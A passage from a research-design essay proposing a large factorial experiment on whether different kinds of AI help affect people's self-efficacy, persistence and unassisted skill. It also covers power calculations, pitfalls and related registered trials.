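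People who can ask for help may use much less of it than people who get it automatically. To keep the amounts equal, the researchers could pair each person in an unrequested group with someone in the matching request group. If the second person asks for help on problems 3, 5 and 9, the assistant helps the first person on the same problems. It could reasonably step in after a long pause. When Luo and colleagues studied people solving puzzles with a help button, the typical pause before a request was longer than about 92% of the same person's other pauses on that puzzle.

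The assistant's answers also need to be equally good in every group. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied people playing the board games Connect Four and Othello with an assistant's help. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move in advance, so its accuracy varied much less between conversations than the way it helped.

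The hints need testing beforehand, because beginners may not be able to use them. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those who got direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only questions to reflect on.

### What each comparison would show

Comparing all the groups that ask for help with all those that get it without asking shows whether it matters who starts the help. The same kind of comparison shows whether the assistant's remark matters and whether answers affect users differently from hints. Comparing these groups with the ninth group shows whether help does harm or whether some kinds just do less good than others.

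The strong claim is that noticing help lowers self-efficacy. If it is true, people should be less confident when a hint comes from the assistant than when they read the same hint in the problem. If the two groups are about equally confident, the claim is wrong for this task.

The weaker claim predicts the most harm in the group that gets full answers without asking, in a way that implies they need help. If these people end up as confident, persistent and skilled as those who get no help, a defender of the claim could still argue that the task didn't matter enough to them. The researchers should therefore recruit people who care about being good with numbers, and measure how much they care before the experiment starts.

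The results may also differ between outcomes. For example, full answers might lower test scores whatever remarks accompany them, while the remarks affect only how people feel. Lost practice would then be the more likely explanation for the loss of skill.

A kinder remark could raise confidence because it is a compliment, so it helps to have a group that gets hints without any remark. If that group is as confident as people who get unrequested hints with the compliment, and both are more confident than people told they seem to be struggling, the implied criticism probably explains the difference.

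### What to measure, and when

| Outcome | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | Confidence, from 0 to 100, in solving problems at several levels of difficulty "on your own" | Before the first problem, after the last one with help, and three weeks later |
| Persistence | Time on a very hard problem before giving up | On the day and three weeks later |
| Unassisted performance | Share of new problems solved without AI | On the day and three weeks later |
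| Sense of control | Ratings of control over the work and of whether the answers reflect one's own judgment | After the last problem with help |
| Rating of the assistant | Satisfaction from 1 to 7 | After each piece of help and three weeks later |

Participants should rate their confidence before each unassisted test, because taking the test will change that confidence. The later test is necessary because performance during practice, or just after it, can be a poor guide to what people retain. In a trial of 120 students that Fan cites, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. A delayed test can also provide evidence against harm. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people randomly assigned to practise writing with an AI tool improved more on a writing test the next day, contrary to lay forecasters' predictions.

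The researchers need to have the same people rate the assistant and take the tests. If people preferred full answers but then did worse on the tests, the experiment would show how much less skilled users might be if a company chose the best-rated assistant. If they preferred hints and also did better, ratings would be a safer guide for choosing an assistant than critics fear.

Ratings of an AI's help can also rise with use even when results don't improve. In the puzzle study by Luo and colleagues, the more often people used the AI's help, the more helpful they rated it, yet neither group with AI made significantly more progress overall than the group without it. People may have used the AI more because they liked it, so this correlation doesn't show that more help caused the higher ratings.

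### How many people?

A study's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant if a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. To compare two groups of equal size, they then need roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

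The 1.96 is the cutoff for a two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it.

| Effect size d | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.45 | 78 |
| 0.72 | 30 |

The effect on the number of fractions solved was about 0.45 standard deviations in Liu's first experiment and about 0.2 in the second, which had better controls. A researcher who relied on the first figure and recruited 78 people per group would have only about a 24% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

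Many studies of AI help are too small to detect such effects. Luo and colleagues planned their study to detect a difference of about d = 0.9. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* compared four people with two, so even an estimated effect of 1.23 was not significant. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% met minimum requirements for statistical power. Small studies can mislead even when they find a significant effect, because only an unusually large estimate will reach significance.

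The factorial design uses people efficiently because everyone in the eight main groups contributes to both the comparison of requested and unrequested help and the comparison of answers and hints. With 98 people in each group, each comparison would have 392 people on each side, enough to detect an effect of 0.2.

The weaker claim, however, is about interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the remark about struggling lowers self-efficacy by 0.3 standard deviations when the help is unrequested but by only 0.1 when the user asked for it. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.2. To estimate it, researchers have to compare four averages, each based on a quarter of the people, so the margin of error is twice as wide as for a single feature's overall effect. Halving that margin takes four times as many people, or 392 in each of the eight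 groups. Detecting an interaction of 0.1 would take about 12,500 people in all.

With 392 people, each group is also large enough to compare with the group that gets no help. The eleven groups total 4,312 people. If a fifth of participants don't return after three weeks, the researchers need to recruit about 5,400.

Large groups are especially important for refuting a claim. With 392 people in each of two groups, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If the two groups' averages were the same, the researchers could rule out all but a very small harm. With 30 people in each group, the same result would be compatible with a harm of half a standard deviation.

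### What could go wrong

Dropping people after assignment because they did poorly in practice can leave the groups unequal, as in Liu's first experiment, where the researchers excluded 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. Researchers should run any test of basic skill before assigning the groups, then analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who never used the assistant.

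If a quarter of the people in the group without help secretly use a chatbot, and it affects them as it affects the group with help, a true effect of 0.2 will look like 0.15. Detecting it would then take about 700 people per group instead of 392. Chen and Yu (2025), in *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, plan to limit how often participants can switch screens, but participants could still use their phones. Contractor and Reyes avoided much of the problem by supervising sessions in person, which would be expensive with thousands of people.

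People's reactions to an assistant may change as the novelty wears off. Several sessions over a month would show whether the effects fade. This is practical even with a large sample. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment on loneliness and emotional dependence with 981 people. The researchers detected no significant effects of the kinds of chatbot and conversation they assigned.

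A person who has to rate their confidence after every hint may work out what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. Asking less often would help, as would including a choice that reveals confidence indirectly, such as whether to try an easy or a difficult problem next. People may also be polite about an assistant they have just been talking to, so Li and colleagues put their questions about it in a separate form, in a new browser tab.

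Suppose an experiment randomly assigns hints and finds that they increase both self-efficacy and persistence. This wouldn't show that people persisted because they felt capable, since self-efficacy itself wasn't randomly assigned. Researchers could test that explanation with a second experiment that changes self-efficacy directly, for example by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants a few problems they are likely to solve before they meet the assistant.

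The same caution applies to how people talk to an assistant. In the game studies by Li and colleagues, people who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better later without it (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). But good players may have had more thoughts to explain. A trial registered in *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot* (Keskar, 2026) would test this kind of behaviour more directly, by training students to use AI in ways that complement their own effort and then giving them a closed-book exam.

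### Trials that test parts of the question

Several other registered trials share some features of the proposed design. In *AI Assistance and Student Problem Solving*, Kubilay and Mumcu (2026) planned to assign about 2,500 students aged 16 to 18 to five groups. Four groups can ask an AI for a solution, which is either correct or incorrect and available either immediately or after a delay. The fifth has no AI. All students then solve a second problem alone and report their confidence in the answer. With 500 students per group, the trial could detect a difference of about 8.8 percentage points in correct answers (d of roughly 0.18). However, confidence in an answer already given differs from self-efficacy for the next problem.

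In *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning*, Abel (2026) plans a similar trial with 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 25, running until August 2027. It examines how time and expected rewards affect people's use of hints. Participants predict how they will do on a test without AI before taking it, so the researchers can compare confidence with skill. All the hints are written in advance, so everyone sees the same help, but participants can't have a conversation as they would with a real assistant.

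Fisman and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and Perceived Competence Bias*, compare AI help with human collaboration and a control group, using self-perceived competence as the main outcome. They planned to include around 400 students, randomised by class across 22 classes. Students in the same class tend to resemble one another, so each additional classmate provides less new information. If 5% of the variation in confidence were between classes, the roughly 130 students in each group would provide only as much information as about 70 independent students. The trial could then reliably detect only differences of about 0.47 standard deviations or more.

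The most realistic trial, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026), studies sales and support workers at a large technology firm, some of whom randomly received AI tools that listen to calls and suggest what to do. The outcomes include the workers' satisfaction and later learning. But the workers got a whole set of tools, so the trial can't isolate the effect of unrequested suggestions. The researchers also registered the trial in May 2026, after the experiment had run in 2024 and 2025, so registration offers little protection against choosing outcomes that already looked promising.

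Most of these trials test people soon after they use the AI. *Investigating the Retrieval Effect with and without AI Support* (Davis and Kumar, 2026) is an exception. Economics students practise recalling material with or without AI, take a graded test without it, and later sit a midterm exam that shows whether any effect has lasted. As far as the public registrations show, none of the trials varies what the help implies about the person who gets it.

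### Linking usage records to skill tests

AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but experiments are still needed because the records may not show why someone starts asking for less help. Suppose Ruth asks for finished slides every week in January and only once in June. The records would look the same whether she had learned to make slides herself, moved to a job without presentations, or switched to another assistant.

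The records also cover some people better than others. Fan combined data on the use of Anthropic's assistant with the educational requirements of 670 occupations and found that measured AI use was much higher in jobs that require a degree than in those that require little preparation. Many of the people in these records probably already have the skills they use, so the records may be of little use for studying people who are still learning.

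In 2026, Fan proposed linking the two kinds of evidence. Students who consent would share their conversations with an ordinary AI assistant, and the researchers would classify who did the planning, writing and checking in each one. The students would also take tests on the same topics without the assistant before the period of use, soon after it and again later. The tests would include new problems to see whether the skill carries over.

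Fan tried a smaller version of this with existing data on 181 university students. They scored much higher on assignments, for which they could use AI, than on supervised exams without it. But the exams had a different format and higher stakes, so the gap could have other causes. The sample was also too small to compare different ways of using AI.

Misclassifying conversations would make effects harder to detect. Suppose students who leave the work to the AI really score 0.4 standard deviations lower than those who do most of it themselves. If the groups are equally large and the researchers misclassify 20% of each, the measured difference shrinks to about 0.24. They would then need about 270 students per group instead of 98. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2, which takes thousands of students.

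Even perfect linked records could not show that a way of using AI caused the loss of skill, because students who are losing interest may also delegate more. Fan therefore proposes making part of the study a randomised experiment, in which the same AI model gives answers, hints, feedback on students' attempts or an evaluation of them. The companies' learning modes would be obvious candidates for this test. As of mid-2026, Fan had found no published evaluation of what students learned from any of them.

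The linked records would be sensitive because a teacher could use them to find out which students had relied on AI. Fan proposes letting students refuse to take part without academic penalty, and having researchers control the data rather than the teachers who grade the students. These safeguards could also make the results more accurate, since students who expect punishment may use another chatbot for the work they want to hide.
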